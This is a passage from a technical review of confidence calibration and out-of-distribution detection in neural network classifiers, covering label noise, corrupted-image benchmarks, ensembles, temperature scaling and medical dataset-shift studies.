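The effect of confusing hard images with unfamiliar ones depends on how the system uses the score. If a low score sends the image to a person, the confusion makes little difference, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues themselves question whether detectors should have to let misclassified images pass. It matters more if the system discards unfamiliar images, or if engineers use the flagged images to decide that the incoming data has changed.

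Only four of the 20 methods had a median of at least 0.6 on misclassified images, and all four use the network's internal features. They depend less on the predicted class, which noise makes unreliable. But two of the four worked well with only one of the three architectures and were often worse than chance with the others. Temperature scaling made things slightly worse, even though it used clean labels. Stopping training early helped almost every method.

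Uniform errors harmed the detection of unfamiliar images more than human errors did at the same rate, although the classifiers were about equally accurate. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that a network can learn which classes or images tend to have unreliable labels and stay confident about the rest. With uniform errors, it would have to lower its confidence on all images, making familiar ones harder to distinguish from unfamiliar ones. Most of the calibration experiments above used uniform noise, so similar tests may exaggerate the damage to detection. Confidence scores are harder to correct when the errors are human, because a formula with a single noise rate no longer describes the errors.

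The problem persisted in a more realistic test, in which networks pre-trained on a large image collection were trained to recognise some bird species or aircraft models but not others. Label noise pushed the AUROC toward 50%, as did choosing unknown species that looked more like the known ones.

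## Experiments with shifted and unfamiliar inputs

In experiments on out-of-distribution data, the labels stay correct and the inputs change. Researchers train a network on an ordinary dataset, then test it on shifted inputs, such as blurred photographs of cats, or on novel-class inputs, which are images of things that weren't in the training data. On shifted inputs, the network's confidence scores should fall by the same amount as its accuracy. On novel-class inputs, they should be as low as possible. Most methods handle one of these cases better than the other.

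### Recalibrating one network or averaging several

Temperature scaling, which recalibrates the scores of a trained network, corrects its usual overconfidence on familiar data but doesn't account for how a shift changes accuracy. Suppose a network is right on 85% of familiar images, and temperature scaling has lowered its average score from 0.95 to 0.85. Blur then reduces its accuracy to 60% but its average score only to 0.75. The network is overconfident again, this time by 15 points, although the temperature was right for the data used to fit it. The method is meant for familiar inputs and can be expected to work on mildly shifted ones at most.

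Averaging methods rely on disagreement between predictions. Where there are many training examples, they push separately trained networks toward the same prediction. Elsewhere little constrains the networks, so their predictions differ and the average score falls. This should help with both kinds of OOD data. Deep ensembles train every network separately, but other methods produce several predictions with less computation. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and averages many passes. Stochastic variational inference learns a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single value, then draws many sets of weights and averages their predictions. Either method can be restricted to the last layer, so the rest of the network runs only once.

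### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues tested all these methods against the plain softmax score. For photographs, they used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. They took 16 types of corruption from earlier work by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, and applied each at five intensities, which gave 80 damaged versions of each test set. Much of the later work also uses these damaged sets, called CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. Ovadia and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes the networks had learned.

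They also tested three other kinds of data:

- Handwritten digits, which they rotated or slid sideways, with images from another dataset, Not-MNIST, as novel-class inputs.
- Newsgroup posts on 20 topics. The classifier learned ten of the topics, and the test included posts on the other ten and sentences from an unrelated collection.
- 37 million records of online advertisements, from which a model predicts clicks. To imitate changing data, they replaced the categories in each record with random ones at an increasing rate.

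Ovadia and colleagues call the ten unseen newsgroup topics "shifted" data, but under the definitions used here they are novel classes, because none of the labels the classifier can choose is correct.

The table shows the lower and upper quartiles of ECE across the 80 corrupted versions of each image dataset.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
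|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Dropout | 2.1% | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.7% | 4.3% | 10.9% |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9% | 13.6% | 29.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Variational inference | 2.9% | 6.4% | 18.7% | – | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

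Temperature scaling was better than plain softmax at every quartile, but its advantage shrank as the damage grew. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was eight times as high at the upper quartile as at the lower one. Ensembles did best under heavy damage, with an upper-quartile ECE of 5.3% on ImageNet, compared with 12.9% for temperature scaling. At the lower quartile on CIFAR-10, however, temperature scaling and dropout both had a lower ECE than ensembles, perhaps because averaging also reduces scores that were already about right.

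An ensemble contains more weights than a single network, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size explained the result by doubling the number of filters in the single networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or heavy damage. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did somewhat better than small ones, but five networks gave most of the benefit. Dropout needs only one stored network, but in these tests that network ran 128 times for each photograph.

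Variational inference did best on the handwritten digits. It had the lowest accuracy on unaltered digits, but its Brier score was much better than the others' when the digits were strongly rotated or displaced, and it was the least confident on the novel-class images. It lost this advantage on larger problems. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on the advertising data its ECE was 25.4% at all three quartiles. A model that predicted "no click" with certainty every time would have roughly the same ECE, since about a quarter of the records are clicks. A ranking of methods on handwritten digits is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on other data.

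The advertising data also weaken the case for ensembles, whose median ECE was 10.0%, slightly worse than the unmodified model's 9.7%, though their Brier score was better. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 8.5%. Temperature scaling raised the median ECE to 11.3% and also worsened the Brier score.

On the newsgroup posts, only ensembles consistently gave lower confidence scores to unseen topics than to familiar ones. Ensembles also did best in a test on bacterial DNA, where the classifier was trained on ten classes of bacteria and tested on those plus 60 others. Even so, fewer than 65% of the answers with a score of at least 0.9 were right. The classifier was about 80% accurate on the ten classes it was trained on, so many of those confident mistakes must have involved the unfamiliar bacteria.

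Later studies support the distinction between rescaling confidence scores and improving how well they rank predictions. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) compares networks' accuracy on the predictions that remain after the least confident ones are rejected. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but did not bring this accuracy closer to the ideal. Ensembles brought it closer because they ranked right answers above wrong ones more often.

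An ensemble can still make calibration worse under heavy shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests models pretrained on satellite images by adding clouds and other damage to the test images. For one model, an ensemble lowered ECE by 0.026 at the third of five severity levels but raised it by 0.027 at the fifth. For another model, under clouds of medium severity, temperature scaling barely changed ECE, which went from 0.400 to 0.403.

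### Recalibrating for a particular shift

Several methods try to make recalibration respond to the input. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, give each input its own temperature:

$$T(x)=a\,(1-q(x))+b .$$

Here $q(x)$ is the share of calibration examples that score no higher than $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted on the calibration set. With $a=b=1$, an input that scores above 90% of the calibration examples gets a temperature of 1.1, and one that scores above only 10% gets 1.9. Low scores, where overconfidence is often worst, therefore shrink more.

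Chakraborty and colleagues report that their method has lower calibration error than other temperature methods, including under severe shift. They argue that $q$ depends on the order of the scores, which shifts mostly preserve even when they change the scores' size. This explanation is incomplete, because $q$ compares each new score with a fixed list of old ones. If fog lowers a photograph's score, $q$ falls and the temperature rises, as it should, but if a shift inflates all the scores, $q$ rises and the temperature falls when the correction should be stronger. Preserving the order also does not guarantee calibration, since accuracy can still drop at every rank.

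Other methods use information about the new data. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that these methods need either samples from each new source or a validation set that imitates the shift by transforming images. The gains can be large if the target domain is known. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks trained on ImageNet photographs and applied to sketches of the same classes had an ECE above 55% before recalibration and often below 15% afterwards. An error of 15 points would still be too large for many uses, and engineers often don't know in advance which shift to prepare for.

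### Scores from distance and density

Another approach is to check whether an input lies near the training data. Mandelbaum and Weinshall's score, which uses the labels of the nearest training examples, is one example. In *Confidence Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Density Modelling*, Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017) explain why the softmax score is a poor measure of this closeness. In a network without additive constants, whose units either pass a signal on or block it, multiplying all pixel values by $k$ also multiplies the logits by $k$. This has the same effect as a temperature of $1/k$, so a brighter image gets a higher score whatever it shows. Real networks do have additive constants, but the effect was still visible when Subramanya and colleagues multiplied the pixels of one photograph by 0.7, 1 and 1.3, which gave scores of 0.88, 0.92 and 0.97.

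Their alternative fits a bell-shaped density to the logits of each class, using the training data. For a new input with logits $z$, Bayes' rule combines the densities with the class frequencies:

$$P(y_i\mid z)=\frac{P(z\mid y_i)\,P(y_i)}{\sum_j P(z\mid y_j)\,P(y_j)} .$$

On handwritten digits, this score fell steadily as noise or blur increased, while the softmax score often stayed high. On ImageNet, the new score fell steadily with noise, but neither score fell steadily with blur. The experiments didn't measure whether the scores matched accuracy, so they don't show that the new score was calibrated.

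Bayes' rule also brings back part of the original problem, because the class probabilities must add up to one. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian densities centred at 0 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A point at 10 is six standard deviations from the nearer centre, so it resembles neither class. Yet its density under the second class is about $e^{32}$ times its density under the first, so Bayes' rule gives the second class a probability of almost exactly 1. Both densities are tiny before normalisation, which would reveal the problem. Density methods therefore work better on novel-class inputs if they keep the raw density as a separate warning.

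A related method, the Gaussian process, bases its predictions on similarity to a set of reference points. In *Beyond Accuracy*, using a Gaussian process as the last layer of a satellite-image model roughly halved the model's overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tried a comparable last layer on CIFAR-10 in 2019. It did no better than the other last-layer methods, which were about as poorly calibrated as plain softmax. The benefit may depend on whether the earlier layers' features separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

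### Teaching a network to report low confidence

A network can also learn from example outliers to give low confidence. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) describes a method by Kimin Lee and colleagues that trains two networks together. One generates images near the edge of the training data, and the other, a classifier, learns to give every class the same probability on those images, so with ten classes the target score is 0.1. This approach is meant for inputs from new classes, and it works only to the extent that the example outliers resemble those that arrive later. It can also make the classifier unsure about images it could have recognised, such as foggy photographs of cats, if the outliers include images that look like them.

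DeVries and Taylor's own method needs no outliers. They add a second output to the network, a confidence value $c$ between 0 and 1, and let the network buy hints during training. The training program mixes the predicted probabilities $p$ with the correct answer $y$, and charges for the help:

$$p'=c\,p+(1-c)\,y,\qquad \text{loss}=-\log p'_{y}-\lambda\log c .$$

Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.2 and $\lambda=1$. Without a hint ($c=1$), the loss is 1.61. With $c=0.5$, the mixed probability rises to 0.6 and the total loss drops to 1.20. If the network had given the true class 0.9, the same hint would raise the loss from 0.11 to 0.74. Training therefore pushes the network to output a low $c$ on inputs that it is likely to get wrong. At test time, the network receives no hints, and $c$ serves as the confidence score.

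The value of $c$ isn't a probability of being right. For a single example, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$c=\min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda}{(1+\lambda)(1-p_y)}\right),$$

so with $\lambda=1$, every example whose true class has a probability of at least 0.5 gets the same $c$ of 1. The scale also depends on a budget for hints. The training program raises $\lambda$ when the network spends more than the budget and lowers it when it spends less. DeVries and Taylor chose a budget that put the best threshold near 0.5. The score can rank inputs, but it would need recalibration before anyone could read 0.8 as 80%.

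They also had to stop the network from memorising its training set. Once it classifies every training image correctly, it has no mistakes left to learn low confidence from, and it starts assigning low confidence to easy images. To prevent this, they randomly cropped, flipped and masked the images.

They tested the method on networks trained on CIFAR-10, with several collections of other photographs as unfamiliar inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed. With the softmax score, 41.6% of the unfamiliar images also passed in one architecture, compared with 19.2% for the learned score. In another, the share fell only from 40.9% to 28.9%. ODIN, a detector that divides the logits by 1,000 and nudges each image toward its predicted class, was better in that second architecture. With a similar nudge added to the learned score, 16.2% of unfamiliar images passed, against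 7.8% for ODIN. (An attacker could use the same kind of nudge to get an unfamiliar image past the detector.)

Both methods had an advantage in this comparison because the experimenters chose the size of the nudge using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar collection. Such images may not exist in practice, so DeVries and Taylor also tried setting the threshold with familiar images that the network had misclassified. This raised the learned score's detection error by about one to two percentage points, a small increase given that no outliers were needed.

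### Optimisation at test time

Instead of changing the training, one can spend more computation on each test input. Harikumar and Rana (2025), in *TRUST*, first record the network's answer $\hat y$, then look for a small change $\Delta$ to the image that makes the network as sure of that answer as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \ell(x+\Delta,\hat y)+\lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert_1 .$$

The second term penalises the total change. The confidence score is the cosine similarity between the network's last-layer features before and after the change, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The idea is that training examples form tight clusters in feature space and the optimisation moves an image to the centre of the nearest cluster, so a typical cat image moves only slightly and a strange image moves a long way. Harikumar and Rana intend the score to rank answers on familiar and shifted inputs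 and to detect novel classes.

On CIFAR-10, a network with an overall accuracy of 92.1% was right on 99.7% of the 60% of images with the highest TRUST scores. For a network trained to avoid inflated logits, using TRUST cut the AURC from 0.009 to 0.006 at the same accuracy. This is the most informative comparison in the study because only the score differs. Several competing scores had an AURC of 0.083, worse than the 0.079 expected from ranking the images at random, so beating them is weak evidence for TRUST. The results table omits the ordinary softmax score of the ordinary network.

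When Harikumar and Rana added noise to the images or changed their brightness, accuracy on the remaining images still rose steadily as they rejected those with low TRUST scores. The accuracy lost under each change grew in proportion to how far the distribution of TRUST scores had moved from that of the training data. An engineer could use this shift in scores as a warning of lost accuracy without new labels. On slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, the AURC was 0.10 for TRUST and 0.14 for dropout.

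The method assumes that the altered image represents a typical member of the class. But an optimiser can often produce very high confidence with changes that form no recognisable pattern, which is how people construct adversarial examples. If this happens, the distance has little to do with the training data. The method is also slow, taking up to 10,000 optimisation steps and several seconds per image, and Harikumar and Rana found it less effective with small networks.

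Test-time adaptation adjusts the network, rather than the image, to the unlabelled inputs that arrive. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports one such method's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C separately for right and wrong answers, and both errors rose as the images were more severely damaged. The error is one minus the average score for right answers and the average score for wrong answers, so the average score must have fallen for right answers and risen for wrong ones. A single temperature can't correct this, because raising it lowers both averages.

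### Newer networks and EUA-Cal

The 2019 results came mostly from networks trained from scratch, and some newer networks behave differently. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025), recent image models tend to be underconfident, and their ECE falls as shift increases, even as accuracy drops. Suppose a model is 85% accurate on familiar images with an average score of 0.75. If damage to the images lowers its accuracy to 77% and its average score to 0.72, the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5. The gap shrinks because accuracy has fallen toward scores that were too low to begin with, not because the scores have become more informative, and further damage could make the model overconfident. The study also reports that temperature scaling readily corrects the underconfidence on familiar images, but this may remove the margin that offset the drop in accuracy under shift.

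In the same study, the model that looks most robust depends on the measure. The BEiT architecture changed least under corruption in both accuracy and ECE, but another architecture, ConvNeXt, had the lowest ECE on the corrupted images.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) finds that classifiers adapted from large pretrained models are much better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. A separate comparison of model sizes indicates that the gain comes from the pretraining itself. Recalibration still helped these classifiers, particularly temperature scaling fitted with the help of novel-class examples.

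Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, change the training instead. They noticed that a network's ECE reached its minimum early in training and then grew, while accuracy improved only a little. Their method, EUA-Cal, saves a copy of the network at that early point (epoch 60 of 200 on CIFAR-10) and uses it as a reference for training the final one. Two extra loss terms penalise the final network for moving away from the early network's probabilities $p^{\text{early}}$ and from a second set of probabilities $q$, which depend on how close the image's features are to the average features of each class in the early network.

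For a single training image with label $y$, the lowest loss is at a weighted average of the three targets:

$$p=\frac{y+\alpha\,p^{\text{early}}+\beta\,q}{1+\alpha+\beta} .$$

Xie and colleagues recommend values between 0.1 and 0.3 for $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With both at 0.2, an image whose label had early probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 gets a target of 0.90. An easier image, with 0.99 and 0.95, gets 0.99. EUA-Cal therefore works like label smoothing, but it smooths a label more when its early probabilities were lower.

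On uncorrupted images, EUA-Cal cut ECE from 3.4% to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.2% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100, with accuracy about the same or slightly higher. On the corrupted versions of both datasets, it had a lower ECE at every intensity than most of the competing methods, which were other ways of training a single network. The image tests included neither temperature scaling nor a deep ensemble, so they don't show whether EUA-Cal would beat the method that did best in 2019. Xie and colleagues also tested language models on unfamiliar sets of questions.

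### How artificial corruptions can flatter a method

CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C make studies comparable, but they favour some methods for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The list of corruptions is public, and a developer who recalibrates or trains on blurred and noisy images is no longer testing the network on unfamiliar corruptions, even if the test images are new.

The benchmarks also favor models with low confidence, because nearly all corruptions reduce accuracy. Suppose a shift lowers accuracy by 20 points and confidence scores by only 10. A model that was perfectly calibrated on clean images becomes 10 points overconfident. A model that was 10 points underconfident becomes perfectly calibrated. The second model can therefore have a lower average calibration error across many corruptions, even though it is worse calibrated on clean images, which will probably be its most common inputs.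 As with noisy labels, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy would show this underconfidence.

Pooling different corruptions can also hide errors. Suppose half the predictions in a bin with a score of 0.8 come from noisy images and are 60% accurate, while the other half come from brightened images and are 100% accurate. The pooled accuracy is 80%, so the bin adds nothing to ECE, even though the score is off by 20 percentage points for both kinds of image. Ovadia and colleagues avoided this by calculating ECE separately for each of the 80 versions. Their upper quartiles also showed failures that an average would have hidden.

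Corrupting images changes only their appearance. The objects, the mix of classes and the way people labelled the images stay the same. Images from a new hospital or country can differ in all these respects at once.

### Good calibration, poor detection

A method that stays calibrated on shifted inputs can still fail to detect novel classes, because calibration depends on the size of the scores, while detection depends only on their order. Raising the temperature lowers the scores of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which may improve calibration under shift but barely change detection. In the 2019 comparison, temperature scaling gave the least certain predictions of any method on images of house numbers, but it became poorly calibrated on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

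In a clearer example, Xie and colleagues trained networks on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and used images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar inputs.

| Training method | ECE on familiar images | AUROC against CIFAR-10 | AUROC against CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5% | 85.0% | 83.6% |
| MbLS | 1.4% | 81.6% | 80.2% |
| BalCAL | 1.5% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
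| PLP | 2.1% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| MaC-Cal | 1.4% | 83.3% | 82.3% |
| EUA-Cal | 1.4% | 86.5% | 84.8% |

All five special training methods greatly improved calibration, but four of them were worse than ordinary training at detecting unfamiliar images, possibly because they lower the scores of familiar images toward those of unfamiliar ones. EUA-Cal improved both calibration and detection, perhaps because it leaves the scores of easy images high. The conflict between calibration and detection was much weaker in networks trained on CIFAR-10, where three of the four other methods detected Tiny-ImageNet images slightly better than ordinary training did. These figures are somewhat uncertain because the datasets overlap. Both contain cats and dogs, for example, so some of the images counted as unfamiliar show familiar things.

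It is a mistake to treat every shifted input as something to detect. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) measures how well scores separate corrupted CIFAR-10 images from clean ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher means better separation. Plain softmax reached 56% at the mildest corruption and 75% at the strongest, while the study's own method reached 59% and 80%. Better separation does not necessarily help someone who needs calibrated scores. If a network classifies 90% of slightly brightened images correctly, its confidence scores on them should average 0.9. A perfect detector would score every brightened image below every clean one. A system with a threshold between the two groups would then send all the brightened images to a person, including the 90% that the network classified correctly.

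## Studies of data as collected in practice

Researchers deliberately created most of the disturbances described so far, by injecting label noise or corrupting photographs. In practice, a hospital might, for example, start admitting different patients or upgrade a scanner, and nobody knows in advance how much this will change the data. The labels used to check the confidence scores may also be wrong.

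### Unfamiliar patients

*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether uncertainty estimates can flag unfamiliar patients in intensive care. The researchers used two American databases, MIMIC-III (21,139 stays at one Boston hospital) and eICU (38,072 stays at many hospitals). About 13% of the patients in each died in hospital. The researchers computed 588 summary numbers for the first 48 hours of each stay from 14 measurements, such as heart rate and blood pH, and trained models to predict death.

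The models included logistic regression, a neural network with and without recalibration, Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and three kinds of ensemble. Most predicted death about equally well, with an AUROC (the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived) between 0.82 and 0.85. Variational inference reached only 0.61 to 0.63. For comparison, Ulmer and colleagues added two density models, which measure only how typical a record is.

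They then left one group of patients at a time out of the training data and checked whether the models were less certain about that group than about familiar patients. They chose groups by sex, ethnicity, admission type and diagnosis, and in MIMIC-III they also used newborns. In this report's terms these are shifted inputs, since every patient still either dies or survives. The models could tell only newborns apart from familiar patients. The density models also failed on the other groups, though less badly.

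Some of these failures are harmless. When men were left out of the MIMIC-III training data, most models still predicted their deaths with an AUROC of 0.85, as good as for patients in general, so there was little need for lower confidence. The failure on emergency admissions is more worrying, because detection was close to chance while the AUROC for predicting death fell to between 0.71 and 0.75 for most models. However, emergencies make up 87% of the MIMIC-III stays, so leaving them out also removed most of the training data, which may explain part of the drop.

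Ulmer and colleagues also imitated faulty records by multiplying one of the 588 numbers by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. Most models became more certain as the multiplier grew. For example, a model might add 0.5 to the logit for death for every standard deviation by which a patient's heart rate exceeds the average. A heart rate two standard deviations above average then adds 1. If a fault multiplies that 2 by 1,000, the heart rate adds 1,000 instead, and the predicted risk becomes almost exactly 100%. An ensemble doesn't help if all its members extrapolate in the same direction. The density models handled these records better, as did variational inference and an ensemble whose training pulls each member toward different random weights.

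The last test used all the patients in one dataset, MIMIC-III or eICU, as out-of-distribution data for models trained on the other. The density models did best again. A few uncertainty methods trained on MIMIC-III recognised eICU patients as unfamiliar, but they failed to recognise MIMIC-III patients after training on eICU, so an engineer could not have relied on them.

### Weather, translation and traffic

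The Shifts dataset covers other fields. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, took most of it from services run by the technology company Yandex. It has three tasks:

- **Weather.** The models predict temperature or the type of precipitation from a collection of 10 million records. The training data come from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April, and the shifted test data from snowy and polar climates between mid-May and early July.
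- **Translation.** The models learn to translate English into Russian mainly from news and parliamentary text. The shifted test data are Reddit posts with slang, bad grammar and missing punctuation.
- **Vehicle motion.** The models see five seconds of traffic and predict where vehicles will go in the next five. The training scenes come from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted test scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor.

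The baselines are ensembles of ten models for weather, three for translation and up to five for traffic. Malinin and colleagues evaluate them with a variant of the risk-coverage curve. They replace the least certain predictions with the true answers, as if a person had taken over, instead of rejecting them, and track the error that remains over the whole dataset. A small area under this curve means that the model makes few errors, or that its uncertainty is highest where it makes them. If the person took over cases in random order, the area would be half the overall error on average. The last column of the table gives this value, calculated from the published errors.

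| Task and measure | Familiar data | Shifted data | AUROC for detecting shifted data | Area under the curve | Area with random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precipitation (accuracy) | 68.2% | 46.7% | 66.2% | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 30.1 | 21.5 | 80.1% | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| Motion (average displacement, lower is better) | 1.03 | 1.30 | 52.1% | 0.258 | 0.541 |

Detecting a shift is a poor substitute for detecting errors. The translation ensemble's uncertainty separated Reddit posts from news fairly well but hardly helped to find bad translations. The motion ensemble's uncertainty did not separate the foreign cities from Moscow, but it identified bad predictions quite well. On the weather task, when Malinin and colleagues measured disagreement between the ensemble's members instead of its confidence, the AUROC for detecting shifted data rose from 66% to 84%,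 but errors became slightly harder to find.

Ensembles mostly did better than single models, as in the laboratory. Ranking temperature predictions by a single model's uncertainty was about as useful as ordering them at random, while the ensemble's uncertainty was clearly better. The exception was in the traffic task, where one of the two kinds of motion model had a larger area with five members than with one when the error was a form of log loss. Shifts doesn't settle whether ensembles are well calibrated, because its baseline results cover only errors and ranking. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* reports that earlier studies disagree on this. Averaging calibrated networks can make the ensemble underconfident, since averaging tends to raise accuracy and lower the scores.

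### Calibration across hospitals and years

More recent medical studies have measured calibration directly. In *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, Ismukhamedova, Bakanova and colleagues (2026) trained a model on intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict death within 30 days from the first six hours of data. They fitted one temperature using data from that hospital, then applied the model and temperature unchanged to three other groups of patients. The gap in the last column is the average predicted risk minus the actual death rate.

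| Patients | AUROC | ECE before temperature scaling | ECE after | Gap in the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston (9,806 held out) | 0.897 | 1.6% | 0.6% | −3.0 points |
| Bern (33,666) | 0.833 | 2.7% | 1.8% | −5.1 points |
| Stanford (2,575) | 0.774 | 3.7% | 3.5% | +16.7 points |
| 208 US hospitals (138,868) | 0.727 | 2.9% | 3.6% | +9.2 points |

Temperature scaling improved calibration in Bern, barely changed it at Stanford and made it worse in the largest group. The ECE figures look small because most patients had a low predicted risk, which leaves little room for error. An alarm would go off for the patients with the highest predicted risk, and for them the Stanford predictions were almost 17 percentage points too high.

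Ismukhamedova and colleagues also found that careless data handling can harm a model's results more than a change of hospital. For the 208 US hospitals, they could match only 18% of the model's inputs. When they filled in missing values by one rule in training and another in testing, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.59 and the average gap grew from 2 to 33 points.

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested two chest X-ray networks trained on one collection, CheXpert, on images from another, MIMIC-CXR. On the new images, ECE was between 2% and 5% for collapsed lungs and between 10% and 18% for fluid around the lungs. Temperatures fitted on CheXpert changed these figures by less than one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that temperature scaling increased the average confidence of wrong answers in all four combinations of network and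 condition. This was inevitable because all four temperatures were below 1, which raises every score. They fitted the temperatures on only 202 images, so the temperatures may have been imprecise even for CheXpert. They also counted findings marked "uncertain" as present in training but left such cases out of the test on the new images, so the treatment of labels changed along with the images.

Calibration can also worsen over time within one population. Lam, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, trained a model on a large US health survey from 2016 to predict which adults had lost six or more teeth, then applied it unchanged to later surveys. By 2024, AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but ECE had risen from 0.7% to 3.5%. The share of people with such tooth loss had fallen from 20% to 16%, while the model's average prediction stayed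 near 20%, so there were only 79 actual cases for every 100 it predicted in 2024. When a risk falls by a similar proportion for everyone, a model still ranks people about as well as before, but its probabilities become too high.

The errors do not always grow steadily. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* follows a score fixed in 2015. For every 100 cases predicted, the surveys recorded about 83 in 2017, 92 in 2019, 102 in 2021 and 90 in 2023. Someone who checked only the 2021 survey would have concluded that the score was still calibrated.

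Calibration also varies between places that use the same model. In *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, three models were adequately calibrated at only 3, 9 and 9 of 47 other hospitals. One model underestimated the risk at some hospitals and overestimated it at others, so no single correction would have worked everywhere. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* found an AUROC of about 0.8 in both London and the North East. On average, though, the predictions were close to correct in the North East (with a wide margin of error) and too low in London, where a predicted risk of 15% would correspond to an actual risk of about 22%.

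A change in equipment can make a threshold just as unreliable. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, describes a British screening programme where a vendor's preset threshold gave a recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) of 48.3%. Local calibration lowered the rate to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled it, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

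Repeated recalibration can compensate for some of these changes. *Emerging algorithmic bias* follows three models of surgical risk from 2014 to 2023. The models were recalibrated whenever monitoring showed that their calibration had worsened, which happened two, four and six times. These updates stabilised the calibration of all three models but restored the accuracy of only one.

### Wrong and disputed test labels

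All these measurements rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. Errors in the outcomes can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, and can also hide real miscalibration. In the earlier two-class example, a perfectly calibrated model with scores of 0.90 had an apparent ECE of 0.08 when 10% of the labels were randomly wrong. With the same labels, a model that is also right 90% of the time but always gives a score of 0.82 would appear perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident by 8 percentage points.

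Even a low false positive rate matters if the outcome is rare. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 5%, and 50 of them really are ill. If the records include 90% of the ill patients and wrongly list 5% of the healthy ones as ill, they contain 45 + 47.5 = 92.5 cases, or about 9%. A perfectly calibrated risk then looks almost 50% too low. Hanada and Futami's correction removes this kind of bias if the annotators' error rates are known well enough.

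Label errors can also inflate a model's measured accuracy when they match the model's own errors. If a model is right on 90 of 100 cases and the labels share five of its ten errors, its measured accuracy is 95%. This can happen when the same labelling program produces both the training and the test labels. Automatic labels are common in large medical collections, and Zhang and colleagues used them for their test on MIMIC-CXR.

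The way people record an outcome can matter too. Lam and colleagues' main survey asked people how many teeth they had lost, and it had 101 cases for every 100 the model predicted. In another survey, examiners counted the teeth, and there were 135 cases for every 100 predicted. The surveys also differed in their participants and in whether wisdom teeth counted, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the recording method.

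Sometimes annotators disagree because a case is ambiguous, and no single label is correct. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) examines the effect of calibrating on single labels in such cases. The study uses CIFAR-10H, which has about 51 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test photograph, and ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose 60 people choose "follows", 30 "neither" and 10 "contradicts". A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 matches the annotators exactly. But if the test set records only the majority answer, a model that gives 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 gets a much better Brier score.

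Dogah fitted one temperature on ordinary held-out data with single labels, and another on the human distributions for half of the test examples. He compared them on the other half using the Brier score between the model's probabilities and the human distributions, without dividing by the number of classes. The difference between the two scores is the part of the error that the second temperature removes.

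| Model and data | Accuracy | Brier score, temperature from single labels | Brier score, temperature from human distributions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 88.6% | 0.139 | 0.136 | 0.003 |
| BERT-base, sentences (SNLI part) | 71.2% | 0.206 | 0.156 | 0.050 |
| BERT-base, sentences (MNLI part) | 53.1% | 0.284 | 0.165 | 0.119 |

Across nine combinations of model and data, the gap was 0.002 to 0.003 for photographs and 0.045 to 0.134 for sentences. The temperatures from the human distributions were 1.3 to 3.5 times as high as the others. Isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve instead of a single number, left similar gaps.

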